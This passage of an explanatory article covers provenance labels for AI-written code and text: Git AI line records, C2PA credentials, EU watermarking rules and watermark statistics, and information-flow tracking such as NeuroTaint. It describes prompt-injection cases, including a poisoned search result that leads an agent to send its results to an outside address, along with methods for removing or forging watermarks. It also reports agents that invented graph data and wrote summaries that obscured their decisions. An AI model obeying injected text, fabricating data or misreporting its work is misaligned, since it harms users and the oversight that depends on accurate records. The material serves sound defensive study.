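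These fixes are encouraging, but it's hard to tell how reliable the labels are now. Under "How accurate is Git AI?", the website explains that agents report what they write, but it gives no error rate. Git AI still lists three known gaps in its tracking: `git mv`, `git replace` and `filter-branch`. Teams can use `filter-branch` to remove a leaked password from a project's entire history, and they could lose the labels in the process. The older *Compatibility and Limitations* page also lists undo and redo, and code that a developer accepts from autocomplete.

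Missing hooks are harder to notice. Git AI reports that GitHub's Copilot command-line tool changed the names of its editing tools, the Codex desktop app began sending longer names, and Cursor added a new tool for applying changes. Each time, Git AI stopped tracking some AI edits without warning. Under the rule in the 1.0 announcement, the next checkpoint before an edit would have marked those lines as human. This is undertainting, and a reader can't tell these labels from correct ones. Treating missing labels as unknown, as the OCaml proposal does, is safer.

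Some agents run on a remote server and commit under their own name, so a developer's hooks can't record their edits. When such a commit has no note, Git AI identifies known agents by their email addresses and usernames and adds an AI label. The label only indicates which agent made the commit.

A formatting program may change the indentation of a thousand lines, or split long lines in two, without altering what the code does. Git's blame command then attributes all of those lines to the formatting commit. A tool that treated these changes as ordinary edits could relabel AI lines as human when a developer ran the formatter, and human lines as AI when an agent ran it. Git AI aims to preserve labels through reformatting and has added a test for files written by several people. It also had to correct for differences in how Windows and Linux mark the end of a line, which had inflated its counts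 of changed code.

Agents also create code without using an editing tool. For example, an agent might run a command that generates a *database migration*, a file of instructions for updating a database's structure. Cursor leaves this case to each implementation but suggests comparing the files before and after the command and attributing the difference to the agent. Git AI attributes such a file to the session and the exact command. This helps trace faults, but an ordinary program, not a model, generated the migration's text. The file is AI-influenced rather than AI-written, and the label `ai` alone doesn't distinguish the two.

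### Tokens, lines, functions and files

Git AI labels lines mostly because Git compares files line by line. Other units are possible. The smallest is a *token*, which is a word or symbol in the code.

| Labelled unit | What has an AI label in the example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| token | almost everything except the "50" and the new sorting code | blame doesn't follow tokens, so another tool must |
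| line | ten of the twelve lines | changing one character can relabel a line |
| function | the whole function | one AI-written line is enough to label it |
| file | all of `search.py` | the label soon covers most files |

A little arithmetic shows how quickly the larger units stop being informative. Suppose AI wrote 10% of a project's lines and these are scattered at random. The chance that a given line is human is 0.9, so the chance that a function of 20 lines is entirely human is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If one AI-written line is enough to label a function, the share of labelled functions is

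1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

So if AI wrote 10% of the lines, 88% of the functions and more than 99.99% of the 100-line files would have a label. If AI wrote only 1% of the lines, the figures would be 18% and 63%. This label creep comes from applying the join to larger units, without any code being run or copied.

In real code, AI-written lines tend to sit together rather than being scattered like this, because an agent asked for a function usually writes most of it at once. If the same 10% came in blocks of ten lines placed at random, a 20-line function would overlap a block about 25% of the time. If AI wrote whole functions and never touched the others, 10% of functions would have a label. The true figure depends on the project, and later edits raise it. When an agent renames a variable throughout a project, it changes single lines in many functions, and each of those lines then counts as AI-written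 under Git AI's rule.

Clustering helps less as AI writes more of the code. If AI wrote half of all lines, at least half of the 20-line functions would have a label even with perfect clustering. In a project like Leith's Extractor, where an agent wrote everything, every label is the same, however much code each one covers.

Labelling a function as AI-written only when most of its lines are would avoid the creep but miss too much. If AI wrote 10% of the lines, scattered at random, fewer than one 20-line function in a million would be more than half AI-written, so nearly all the AI code would lose its label. Even a single line can contain a serious flaw, as the shop's database query did. It is better to store labels by line and calculate a share or a warning for larger units when someone needs one, because nobody can recover line labels from a record that covers only the file.

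### What the records cost

Git keeps all of a repository's AI notes under one shared reference. To upload new notes, a developer's computer must first download everyone else's and merge the two sets, then try again if another upload gets there first. Git AI reports that some uploads fail in repositories that receive about 1,000 commits an hour, and those users' notes are lost from the shared copy. Users must also resolve conflicting notes by hand unless they have chosen a merge strategy, according to Arch Linux's *git notes*, a copy of the Git manual.

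Git AI now offers very large projects a separate server for notes, which removes the contention but takes the labels out of the repository. Anyone who copies the code also needs access to the server to read the labels. The tool has also become heavier. Version 1.0 was advertised as having no background program, but current versions use one to track Git operations without slowing them down.

Line ranges take up little space. Session logs are much larger, since they can include every instruction, every file the agent read and every command it ran. whogitit, a similar tool, puts the text of prompts directly in the Git note, according to its *Data Formats* documentation. The prompts then stay with the code they explain, but the notes can grow large. whogitit warns the user when a note exceeds 512 kilobytes and rejects any above 4 megabytes.

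Prompts in a shared repository are also a privacy risk. While debugging the order function, the developer might have pasted in a real customer's name and address, which anyone with access to the notes could then read. Git AI scans and redacts sessions and stores them outside Git, leaving only a link in the note. In its team version, only the person who created a raw transcript can read it. This keeps managers from reading developers' conversations, but it could prevent the auditor from finding out what the assistant had read before writing the function, especially if the developer has since left. The link is also useless if someone deletes the transcript.

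The Idaho team tested how well full logs work in practice. TMAP8 follows a strict quality standard from the nuclear industry, so the team wanted to trace every change. They used agents to build two *validation cases*, which are simulations compared with published experiments. They built one with Claude Code and the other with Codex. The second case took about 70 commits, some made only by humans. The team saved the machine-readable logs and linked them to the work, and their rules also called for a version that people could read.

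The readable version was the weak point. Bhave and colleagues observed that summaries written by AI "abbreviated or obscured the agent's actual decision-making in notable ways". They don't report how often this happened, and two cases are a small sample, but some of the agents' decisions mattered a great deal. In the first case, the agent left a term out of an equation where the original paper was ambiguous, so the model overestimated how much tritium stayed trapped. In the second, the agent invented some of the data points it was supposed to read off a graph and expressed no doubt about them. People caught both errors. A line label would have correctly shown that AI wrote the equation, but not that it had dropped a term.

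Keeping every raw log avoids depending on summaries, but the files accumulate quickly, so the team suggests keeping full logs of recent work and compressing or simplifying older ones. Simplified logs could have the same fault as the summaries, and they may be all that remains if an investigation begins a year after the code was written. The team also proposes adding instructions to AGENTS.md that tell agents to preserve key decisions and prompts in their summaries, but the agents neglected that file in long sessions.

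## Marking AI-written text in documents

Line-level records work because programmers keep their code in Git, but most documents have no equivalent. The developer's AI-drafted paragraph starts in a chat window, goes into the design document, and may later appear in a manual or an email. Each time, someone copies only the words and not the file they were in, so a mark on text is of limited use unless it survives copy and paste.

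| Mark | Where it is | After someone pastes the text elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| editor's log | the editing tool's own records | stays behind |
| office label | the document file | normally stays behind |
| signed credential | the file's metadata | stays behind |
| watermark | the choice of words | goes with the text |

Only the watermark passes this test. But detecting a watermark takes far more than a paragraph of text, and few people outside the AI companies can run a detector.

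### Logs and labels in the editor

Grammarly Authorship, an add-on for word processors such as Google Docs and Microsoft Word, tracks the origin of prose roughly as Git AI does for code. While it is switched on, it logs which passages the writer typed, which she pasted and which an AI tool generated. It can then produce a report that colours the text by origin and replays the writing session. A student might use the report to show a teacher how she wrote an essay.

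When the developer pastes in her paragraph, the log will show that it arrived all at once. It may also show that she copied it from a chatbot's web page, if the tool had access to that page. But if she retypes it, the log will show ordinary typing. The log is therefore good evidence for a writer who wants to prove she did the work, but it won't reliably expose one who is hiding something. It also covers only one document, so if a colleague pastes the paragraph into the manual, a new history starts there with no link to the old one.

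Microsoft Purview, a system for managing company data, labels whole files instead. A company ranks a set of sensitivity labels, such as "Public", "General" and "Confidential". When Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, drafts a document from labelled files, the new document inherits the highest-ranked label among them:

label of new document = highest of (label of source 1, …, label of source n).

If the developer asks Copilot to combine a general style guide with a confidential incident report, the result is marked confidential, even if it contains nothing secret. This is an application of Denning's join in an office product.

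Purview's labels concern secrecy, so a document that Copilot drafts from public files gets the same label as one a person typed. A file can have only one of the company's sensitivity labels at a time, so if a company added an "AI draft" label and ranked it highest, it would replace "Confidential". A provenance system would need to store AI origin and confidentiality separately and apply the join to each. Inheritance also depends on Copilot having a record of its sources. If a person copies a paragraph from a confidential file into a blank document, the label normally isn't copied with it.

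### Signed credentials on files

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes an open standard for embedding signed notes in files. OpenAI, which sits on the group's steering committee, says the method combines metadata with cryptographic signatures.

The program that makes a file computes a hash of its contents, writes a statement such as "Claude made or processed this file", and signs the two together with a private key. Anyone can later recompute the hash and check the signature with the matching public key. The hash won't match if someone has altered the contents, and the signature check will fail if someone has altered the statement. If both checks pass, that is strong evidence that the company's software made that statement about that exact file.

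The weakness of C2PA metadata is that software can remove it without changing the picture. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots among the ways a file can lose its metadata, and OpenAI adds uploading and sharing. People can do all of these without meaning to deceive anyone. A program that doesn't support C2PA may leave the metadata out when it writes a new copy, which then looks like a file that never had any.

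Claude attaches credentials to images in formats such as PNG, JPEG and SVG, and anyone can read them with a free checker. If Claude drew a diagram for the design document, the image file would have a credential, but the paragraph beside it would not, because text copied from a chat window has no file to hold one. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's image tools have added an invisible watermark alongside the credential since May 2026, so an image that loses one mark may keep the other.

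### The European marking rule

European law is the main reason AI companies expanded text marking in 2026. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its audio, image, video and text output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Providers that break the rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026).

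The duty began on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, under a grace period described in Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June, explains how to comply. By the end of July about 190 organisations had signed it, and the European Commission has confirmed that signatories can rely on it to demonstrate compliance. Anyone else must show that their own methods are adequate. Garina notes that no single technique meets all four requirements, so the code encourages providers to combine several. The law firm PLMJ lists signed metadata and watermarks among them. Providers can also log what their models produce, which suits text better than pictures, but a log alone isn't enough.

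United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* points out that the code exempts very short text from watermarking. The limit is 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 150 English words, so the developer's paragraph could easily fall below it.

A separate rule requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. In *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, Stan (2026) finds it odd that a fully AI-written article can appear without a visible label while an email that Claude only proofread may contain a hidden mark. The draft guidelines exclude ordinary spelling and grammar correction from the marking duty.

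Treating the two marks differently makes some sense, though, because an editor's review endorses the text without changing who wrote it. The review can justify removing the visible warning, but the hidden mark should stay.

### How a watermark gets into the words

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. In "This function returns the customer's … orders", it might consider "latest" and "newest" equally likely, and no reader would mind which it chose. A watermark uses many small choices like this one:

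1. The watermarking software takes a secret *key* and the few tokens just before the gap.
2. From these it computes a set of numbers. They look random, but anyone with the key can reproduce them.
3. The numbers influence whether the model writes "latest" or "newest".
4. Later, a detector with the same key recomputes the numbers for each position in a text and calculates a score for how well the words agree with them. Human writing should agree only by chance.

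There are two main ways to do step 3. A *biased* watermark uses the numbers to divide the vocabulary into a favoured list and an unfavoured one, with a new division at each position, and makes favoured words somewhat more likely. This slightly changes how the model writes. A *seeded* watermark leaves the probabilities alone and replaces the random number generator. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are just as random, but someone who knows pi could later recognise the game from them.

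Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a seeded method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes how SynthID-Text chooses words by tournament. In the smallest version, the software draws two candidates using the model's ordinary probabilities and uses the key to assign each a *g-value* of 0 or 1. The candidate with the higher value wins, and a coin toss settles ties. The real method uses more candidates and several rounds.

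The tournament doesn't favour any word in the long run. Suppose a word has probability *p*. It fills both places with probability *p*², and exactly one place with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), in which case it wins half the time on average over all possible keys. Its overall chance of winning is

*p*² + ½ · 2*p*(1 − *p*) = *p*,

the same as without the watermark. But the winners have high g-values more often than chance would predict. The detector averages the g-values over the whole text and gets about 0.5 for unmarked writing and somewhat more for marked writing.

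Nemecek and colleagues tested whether watermarking harms prose, using the public version of SynthID-Text on two openly available models and 500 prompts. The watermark changed the text no more than running the model again with a different random seed did. However, seeded methods make answers to the same prompt more alike when the key stays the same. OpenAI's method, textGrain, sets an "entropy budget" to balance the strength of the mark against the model's randomness. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) reports that this makes the mark harder to find.

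### How much text a detector needs

The biased method with two lists makes for the simplest arithmetic. Suppose half of all words fall on the favoured list by chance, and 60% do in marked text. For a text of *n* words, the detector computes

score = (favoured words − *n*/2) / (½√*n*),

where the bottom line is the standard deviation that chance alone would produce. Fully marked text has 0.1*n* more favoured words than expected, so its score averages 0.2√*n*. At 400 words that is 4, which unmarked text would reach only about once in 30,000 tries.

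If a person wrote half the words, the favoured share drops to 55% and the average score drops to 0.1√*n*, which reaches 4 at 1,600 words. In general, if AI wrote a fraction *f* of the text, the detector needs 400/*f*² words.

| Share written by AI | Favoured words | Words needed for a score of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 400 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,600 |
| 25% | 52.5% | 6,400 |
| 10% | 51% | 40,000 |

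If the developer's paragraph is 100 words long, it will score about 2 on its own, and one unmarked paragraph in 44 would score at least 2. If the paragraph is part of a 1,000-word design document otherwise written by people, the expected score for the whole document is 0.6. More than a quarter of entirely human documents would score higher than that.

Dilution is the opposite of label creep. As people add text, the watermark fades until the detector can't distinguish it from chance. Testing each passage separately might reveal a 400-word marked block inside a long manual, but each extra test could also raise a false alarm. With 1,000 passages and a z-score threshold of 4, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 3%.

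Detection rates for real watermarks vary a good deal. OpenAI reported that its detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of unmarked text. Detection was substantially lower for mathematics. Nemecek and colleagues detected 39% of SynthID-marked prose at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. These results don't show which watermark is better, because the tests used different models and prompts, and Nemecek and colleagues used a plain average of g-values rather than the trained detector Google also provides. Both sets of results suggest that a short passage will often escape detection even if nobody has edited it.

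### Which companies mark text, and who can check

Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models launched since 2 August 2026 and has added the watermark to older models. The watermarked models range from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2 and include models available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The watermark applies worldwide, and Nemecek and colleagues report that users can't turn it off. For six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

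In October, OpenAI announced that it would watermark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the European Union over the following weeks. Customers who build on its models can turn on the watermark anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with "significant limitations". Google has used SynthID-Text to watermark Gemini's text since 2024 and has released the method's code. Anyone can therefore watermark an open model's text with their own key, but they can't test a text for Gemini's watermark without Google's key.

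Access to detectors is also limited. Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to organisations such as regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, and to some companies that must check their own Claude output to comply with the Act. OpenAI considers applications from researchers and expert organisations case by case, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. The shop's auditor may therefore be unable to check the design document. Scott Aaronson, who proposed an early seeded watermark in 2022 and has worked at OpenAI, was "gratified" that the law passed but "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools, according to *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026).

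Even with access, the auditor would need a separate detector for each company, because each provider uses its own keys and they have no shared way to check a text. If the developer had Claude draft the paragraph and ChatGPT rewrite it, Claude's mark might disappear and OpenAI's, if switched on, would replace it. The auditor would then identify ChatGPT as the last model to reword the text but miss that the ideas came from Claude.

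A detected mark shows only that Claude probably processed the text. Anthropic warns that the mark doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. If a person writes an essay in French and Claude translates it, the English version has a full mark because Claude chose every English word. That text is AI-written in the sense used so far, although the argument is entirely the person's. If the colleague rewrites the developer's paragraph in her own words, the text is AI-influenced but has little or no mark. A missing mark is weaker evidence than a detected one. A person may have written the text, or it may be too short, heavily edited, or from another company's model.

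Proofreading was a particular worry when Anthropic announced the scheme. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warned that press officers who used Claude to tidy up a press release could leave an AI signature in it. Anthropic replied that a light edit leaves almost nothing to detect, because the watermark applies only to words Claude chooses. The two-list arithmetic supports this, giving an expected score of 0.13 if Claude corrects 20 words in a text of 1,000. A request to "make this flow better" could leave more to detect, because Claude might rephrase every sentence.

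Another objection was that the mark might secretly identify users. Anthropic denies that the mark contains identifying information, and the published method includes none. But Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could give each customer a different key and identify the customer by checking which key matches. Nobody outside the company could detect this without an independent audit of how it manages its keys, and no accredited body exists to carry one out.

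### Why code has a weaker mark

A watermark can only use positions where more than one next token is sensible. After "2 + 2 =", there is only one sensible next token, regardless of the key. Code has many such positions, because a missing bracket or a misspelled variable name will break the program.

The two-candidate tournament shows how much this matters. The key has an effect only if the two draws produce different words. If they do, the winner has a g-value of 1 three-quarters of the time, instead of half. The average g-value is therefore

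0.5 + 0.25 × (chance that the two draws differ).

When "latest" and "newest" each have probability 0.5, the draws differ half the time and the average is 0.625. If a closing bracket has probability 0.99 and one alternative has 0.01, the draws differ about 2% of the time and the average is 0.505. The excess over 0.5 is about 25 times smaller in the second case. A detector would therefore need over 600 times as many tokens, because the amount of text it needs grows with the square of that ratio.

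Nemecek and colleagues tested SynthID's watermark on 364 programming problems. They compared marked and unmarked programs using AUROC, the chance that a random marked sample scores higher than a random unmarked one. Random guessing would give 0.5. SynthID got 0.55 on one model and 0.57 on the other, compared with 0.78 and 0.82 for prose. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. Most of the code samples were also short, which made detection harder.

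Watermarking made no measurable difference to code from one model, although many users had feared it would damage their code. With the other model, 60.7% of marked programs passed their tests, compared with 63.8% of unmarked ones. The watermark offers very little benefit in return for this small drop, since it is nearly undetectable. Anthropic says that Claude can still watermark arbitrary choices in code, such as the wording of comments, but a formatter or another developer may change them. A line-level record is a much better way to label code than a watermark.

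Adding a watermark to existing text doesn't fully solve the problem. In *How good is post hoc watermarking with language model rephrasing*, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues had a model reword text and watermarked the new wording. This worked well on Wikipedia articles and books but was harder for code, because the reworded code has to stay correct.

### When a detector flags human writing

A false alarm can harm the writer if a school or employer acts on it. A provider can set a watermark detector's threshold so that it is meant to flag only, say, 1% of unmarked texts. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, tested this guarantee with 1,000 random keys per watermark and found that it often fails.

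The 1% is often an average over all possible keys, but a company uses one key for a great deal of text. Suppose 90% of keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag a tenth of it. The average is 1%, but a company with an unlucky key would wrongly flag one human-written text in ten. In a two-list watermark, a key is unlucky if it favours common pairs of words, such as "of the". On the worst dataset, about 15% of the keys for the standard two-list method flagged more than 1.5% of unmarked texts. For textGrain, which Dao and colleagues rebuilt from OpenAI's technical report, it was 4.5%.

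Some detectors, including SynthID's trained detector, set their threshold using samples of unmarked text, so the threshold is right only for similar text. When Dao and colleagues set it using ordinary web pages, it worked on other web pages. On Python code, all 1,000 keys exceeded the limit on false positives, and the average key flagged over a third of the unmarked programs as AI-generated. Google and Anthropic haven't disclosed which detector they use, and they may set a separate threshold for code. But no sample will resemble every kind of text that people submit to a public detector, such as poems, contracts and shopping lists.

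The fix for the unlucky keys is to require more evidence before flagging a text. If the average false-alarm rate over all keys is at most *a* × *d*, then at most a fraction *d* of keys can have a rate above *a*, because otherwise those keys alone would push the average too high. For an overall target of 1%, Dao and colleagues set both *a* and *d* to 0.5%, so the detector's average false-alarm rate can be at most 0.0025%. After this change, no key of any watermark they could apply it to had a false-alarm rate above 1.5%. For textGrain, detection of 1,000-token passages stayed at 99.9%, but detection of shorter passages fell more. The fix doesn't work for SynthID's trained detector, which has no guaranteed average false-alarm rate.

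Tools that look for the style of AI writing, such as Pangram and GPTZero, don't need a key and work on text from any model, but they offer no guarantee about false alarms. *Synthetic Text Detection in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) compared two of these style-based detectors with six watermarks and found that the detectors did better on short texts, while the watermarks held up better when someone swapped individual words.

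### Rewording, translation and forgery

Light editing leaves part of a watermark in place, but the part shrinks quickly. Rijo reports that detection of OpenAI's watermark dropped to 17% after someone changed a quarter of the words. A rough calculation shows why. According to Dao and colleagues, textGrain and SynthID both compute each choice from the four preceding tokens. A position still counts towards the score only if that token and the four before it are all unchanged. If an editor changes a quarter of the tokens at random, the share of positions that survive is

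0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24.

In the two-list example, a text that originally needed 400 words would now need about 7,100. A watermark that used only one preceding token would keep 0.75², or 56%, of its positions. But Dao and colleagues found that such watermarks have more unlucky keys, because common word pairs are so frequent. Designers therefore have to balance resistance to editing against the risk of false alarms on human text.

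Thorough paraphrasing does more damage, though long texts can retain enough of the original wording to be detected. In tests of a two-list watermark, detecting the mark after people had heavily reworded the text took about 800 tokens on average. Paraphrasing with a second language model takes much less effort and also weakens the mark substantially. United Nations University describes a more targeted method from 2025 that rewrites mainly the words where the model had the most choice, which hold most of the signal. Nemecek and colleagues cite a theoretical result that someone who can generate rewrites and judge their quality can remove any watermark that preserves the text's quality. A removal tool for Claude's mark collected over 10,000 stars on GitHub within a week of Anthropic's announcement, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

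Translation by another tool replaces every word, leaving the detector little to compare. Mohamed and Gubri (2025), in *Is Multilingual LLM Watermarking Truly Multilingual?*, recover some of the signal by translating the suspect text back before testing it. On average, this raised detection by 37 percentage points at a 1% false-alarm rate. The person running the detector has to either suspect a translation or try many languages, which raises the risk of false alarms.

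Forgery is the opposite attack, in which someone makes human writing appear to be a model's. A study for the European Commission (2026) treats how hard a mark is to learn and forge as part of its reliability. United Nations University describes experiments at ETH Zurich, presented in 2024, in which researchers queried watermarked models many times and learned enough about the hidden patterns to imitate or remove them. They succeeded over 80% of the time and spent less than $50 on queries per watermark. The experiments predate Claude's watermark, so they don't show how easily someone could forge that one.

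A forger may not need to learn the pattern. Anyone with access to Claude can ask it to reword another person's essay, and the new version will have a genuine mark. A forger can also change a few words in a long marked text. Adding "not" to a safety instruction that Claude wrote, for example, barely changes the detector's score, so the detector still links the altered instruction to Claude. The same change would invalidate a C2PA signature if the instruction was still in its original signed file.

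## Passing labels through a language model

Commit tags, line-level records and watermarks describe text that a model has already written. How much anyone can trust that text also depends on what the model read first, and labels are hardest to follow from input to output when they pass through a language model. When the coding assistant reads some project files and a web page and then writes twelve lines of code, a tracker can't determine which parts of the input shaped which lines.

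A typical language model chooses each token by combining information from all the tokens before it, with weights that are rarely exactly zero. The new token then becomes part of the input for the next one. Every word of the help page can therefore affect every token of the function, even if the function repeats none of those words. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, contrast this with ordinary programs, where a tracker can have a fixed rule for each operation. They also warn against inferring influence directly from attention weights, partly because models often give a lot of attention to tokens that contribute little.

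### The safe rule and its cost

The cautious solution is to assume that every input affected the answer and apply the join to all of them:

label(answer) = label(input₁) ⊕ … ⊕ label(inputₙ).

FIDES, which enforces trust levels on agents, uses this rule. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced FIDES, calls the rule "sound but may be overly conservative". Sound means that an answer never gets a trusted label if untrusted input could have shaped it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small programming language for agents and proves a form of noninterference for every program in it. Because models sample words at random, the guarantee is that changing an untrusted input does not change the probability of any trusted result. The guarantee doesn't cover what someone could learn from whether the program finishes.

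The rule quickly becomes too strict. Suppose an assistant reads 40 documents and each has a 5% chance of being untrusted, independently of the others. On average only two are untrusted, but the chance that at least one is, and so that the whole answer is untrusted, is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87.

The figure is 40% for ten documents and 99.8% for an agent that reads 40 new documents at each of three steps and keeps its earlier results. (Untrusted documents often arrive together, for example from one website, which would lower these figures.) *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this "label explosion" and describes passing labels through models as an open problem.

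Saving the answer to a file spreads the label further. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for AI agents, keeps one label for each file and preserves it between sessions. When a later command reads the file, *Flowsh* combines the file's label with the command's, so one untrusted paragraph in the shop's design document would affect everything an agent did after opening it. When a tool supplies no label, *APPA* (2026) keeps a list of unresolved sources beside the known label until an approved classifier assigns each one a level. This is a more precise version of the "unknown" label in the OCaml proposal.

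All of this concerns trust levels. The label "AI-written" needs no join, because the model chose the words whatever it had read.

### Regenerating the answer from fewer inputs

Siddiqui and colleagues reduce label creep by checking whether the model needed the untrusted documents. If it didn't, the system throws away the first answer and has the model write another without them. For the order function, the steps would be:

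1. The assistant writes the function after reading the project files and the help page.
2. The system measures how likely the model would have been to write the same function without the help page.
3. If the function is almost as likely, the system removes the page and has the model write a new function from the project files alone.
4. The system returns the new function with the label of the project files. If the page made too much difference in step 2, it keeps the original function and the untrusted label.

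The measure in step 2 is *perplexity*, which is low when the model finds a text predictable. If the model gives the *n* tokens of an answer probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

The system drops the untrusted documents if doing so raises the perplexity by no more than a tolerance, λ. Suppose λ is 0.2, the answer has ten tokens, and each has probability 0.8 with the help page and 0.7 without it. Dropping the page raises the perplexity from 1.25 to 1.43, which is within the tolerance, so the system drops it. But if one token is an unusual package name that only the page mentions, its probability without the page might fall to 0.0001. Even if the other nine stay at 0.8, the perplexity rises to 3.07, so the system keeps the page.

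Testing every combination of 40 documents would take about a trillion comparisons. The method instead groups documents by label, so a system with only "trusted" and "untrusted" labels needs one comparison and, if the untrusted documents can be left out, one new answer. The number of model calls can still grow exponentially when documents have many different labels and none ranks above another.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on two versions of Llama 2, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, in three experiments:

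- **Personal records.** Each question came with 14 documents, each with its own label, so there were 16,384 possible combinations. The method found exactly the right ones for 86% of questions with either model. Asking the model which documents it had used worked for 1.6% of questions with the small model and 12.7% with the large one.
- **News articles.** The team paired trusted and untrusted articles on similar topics and had GPT-4 generate 3,465 questions and answers about them. The join was unnecessarily strict for 647 questions. The method corrected 57% of these with the small model but only 39% with the large one.
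- **Agent conversations.** Of 40 conversations in which an assistant searched the web, email or a calendar, 20 allowed a better label. The method found it in 17 with the small model and 19 with the large one.

The first two experiments tested influence on a reference answer instead of one the model had written, which probably made the task easier. The results were also sensitive to λ, and the best value differed between the records and the news articles.

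### If the influence estimate is wrong

If the estimate is wrong, the guarantee on the label still holds, because the system writes a new answer without the documents it dropped rather than putting a better label on the first answer. But the system can no longer guarantee that the new answer is as good as the first.

This could happen with the package name. In an answer of 200 tokens, the same single change would raise the perplexity only from 1.25 to 1.31, so the system would wrongly treat the page as unimportant and remove it. Without the package, the rewritten function would be safer if the package was malicious, but might not work if it was necessary. In the news experiment with the small model, the method dropped a necessary article in 23% of the cases where it raised the label. With the large model, it did so in 19%. The system can also make the opposite error, overestimating a document's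 influence and keeping an unnecessarily strict label on the answer.

If a system kept the original answer and removed the page's label from it, instead of generating a new answer, a wrong estimate could let the malicious package name into trusted code.

An attacker can still affect which label the system returns. Siddiqui and colleagues note that distracting material could keep the system from reaching a better label, making the answer unusable for tasks that require trusted input. This is an implicit flow, since the untrusted page affects whether a trusted answer appears but not its wording. The method also assumes that the original labels are correct. If a trusted teammate copies the help page's advice into the team's wiki, the system can generate the same advice from the wiki and label it trusted. Siddiqui and colleagues count this as a benefit because the teammate has endorsed the advice,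 but she may have pasted it without checking.

The direct way to measure an input's influence is to remove it and run the model again. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) treats this as the reference standard. One extra run per answer gave the same result as four runs about 97% of the time, but that figure is optimistic because the one run was also among the four. With two pieces of outside information, the paper's experiments needed eight extra runs per answer. Testing pieces one at a time can also miss influence. If two web pages recommend the same package, removing either one doesn't change the answer, because the other remains. Siddiqui's method avoids this problem for trust levels by removing all the untrusted documents at once.

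Training can make these checks take less computation. *Did the Model Use That?* uses extra runs to work out which information mattered, then trains a model to output this along with its answer. The training helps to some extent even when several pieces of information compete. But the model generates this report itself, so the report can't provide the guarantee that comes from rewriting the answer without the untrusted documents.

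### NeuroTaint

NeuroTaint, which Cai and colleagues released in April 2026, reads the log of everything an agent did after the agent has finished, and tries to connect each sensitive action, such as sending an email, to the untrusted material that influenced it. It can't stop those actions, but it can examine evidence that would take too long to check while a user waits.

NeuroTaint first builds a *provenance graph*. Each point in the graph is one use of a tool, with its arguments, session and taints. Each link records which source the taint came from, how NeuroTaint detected it, and with what confidence. When the agent saves a note to its memory, NeuroTaint stores the note's labels alongside it. It also saves the whole graph at the end of the session and reloads it at the start of the next.

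In one of the paper's examples, an agent stores a note containing a confidential forecast that "Project Atlas" will earn $84.6 million. Days later, in a new session, a user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the note and includes the figure. A tracker that didn't save its labels between sessions would record only that the agent read its own memory. NeuroTaint restores the label when the agent retrieves the note, then checks whether the forecast reached the report.

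It checks for copied or reworded content with up to four tests, starting with the cheapest:

| Test | What it compares | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| planted marker | whether a random string added to the source appears in the action | exact match |
| shared wording | the longest sequence common to both texts, divided by the length of the shorter text | 0.15 |
| similar meaning | numerical summaries of the two texts, from a small language model | 0.60 |
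| similar meaning, in pieces | the action and a few sentences of the source at a time | 0.60 |

The last test is useful when a long, otherwise harmless web page contains one malicious paragraph, because comparing the whole page would lower the similarity score. For text that the agent retrieved from memory, NeuroTaint raises the similarity threshold to 0.85.

Even if the tests find nothing, the source may still have changed the agent's decision. In another example, a poisoned search result tells an agent to send its results to an outside address before running any code. The agent obeys, but the text it sends contains nothing from the poisoned page. NeuroTaint replaces the page with something neutral, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the same action. If the model answers no, NeuroTaint treats that as evidence that the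 page influenced the agent.

According to the prompt in the paper, the model predicts what the agent would have done, which takes less compute than running the agent again but is less reliable. The confidence score is the model's own estimate, not a measured probability. In a related test, *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) had models predict whether an attacker's text could pass through a model call and reach a dangerous operation in a program. GPT-5.5 saw the code, the prompt template and the output of the model call, and its F1 score was 50%, which gives some reason for caution. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases found), and a perfect score is 100%.

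### TaintBench and what its scores mean

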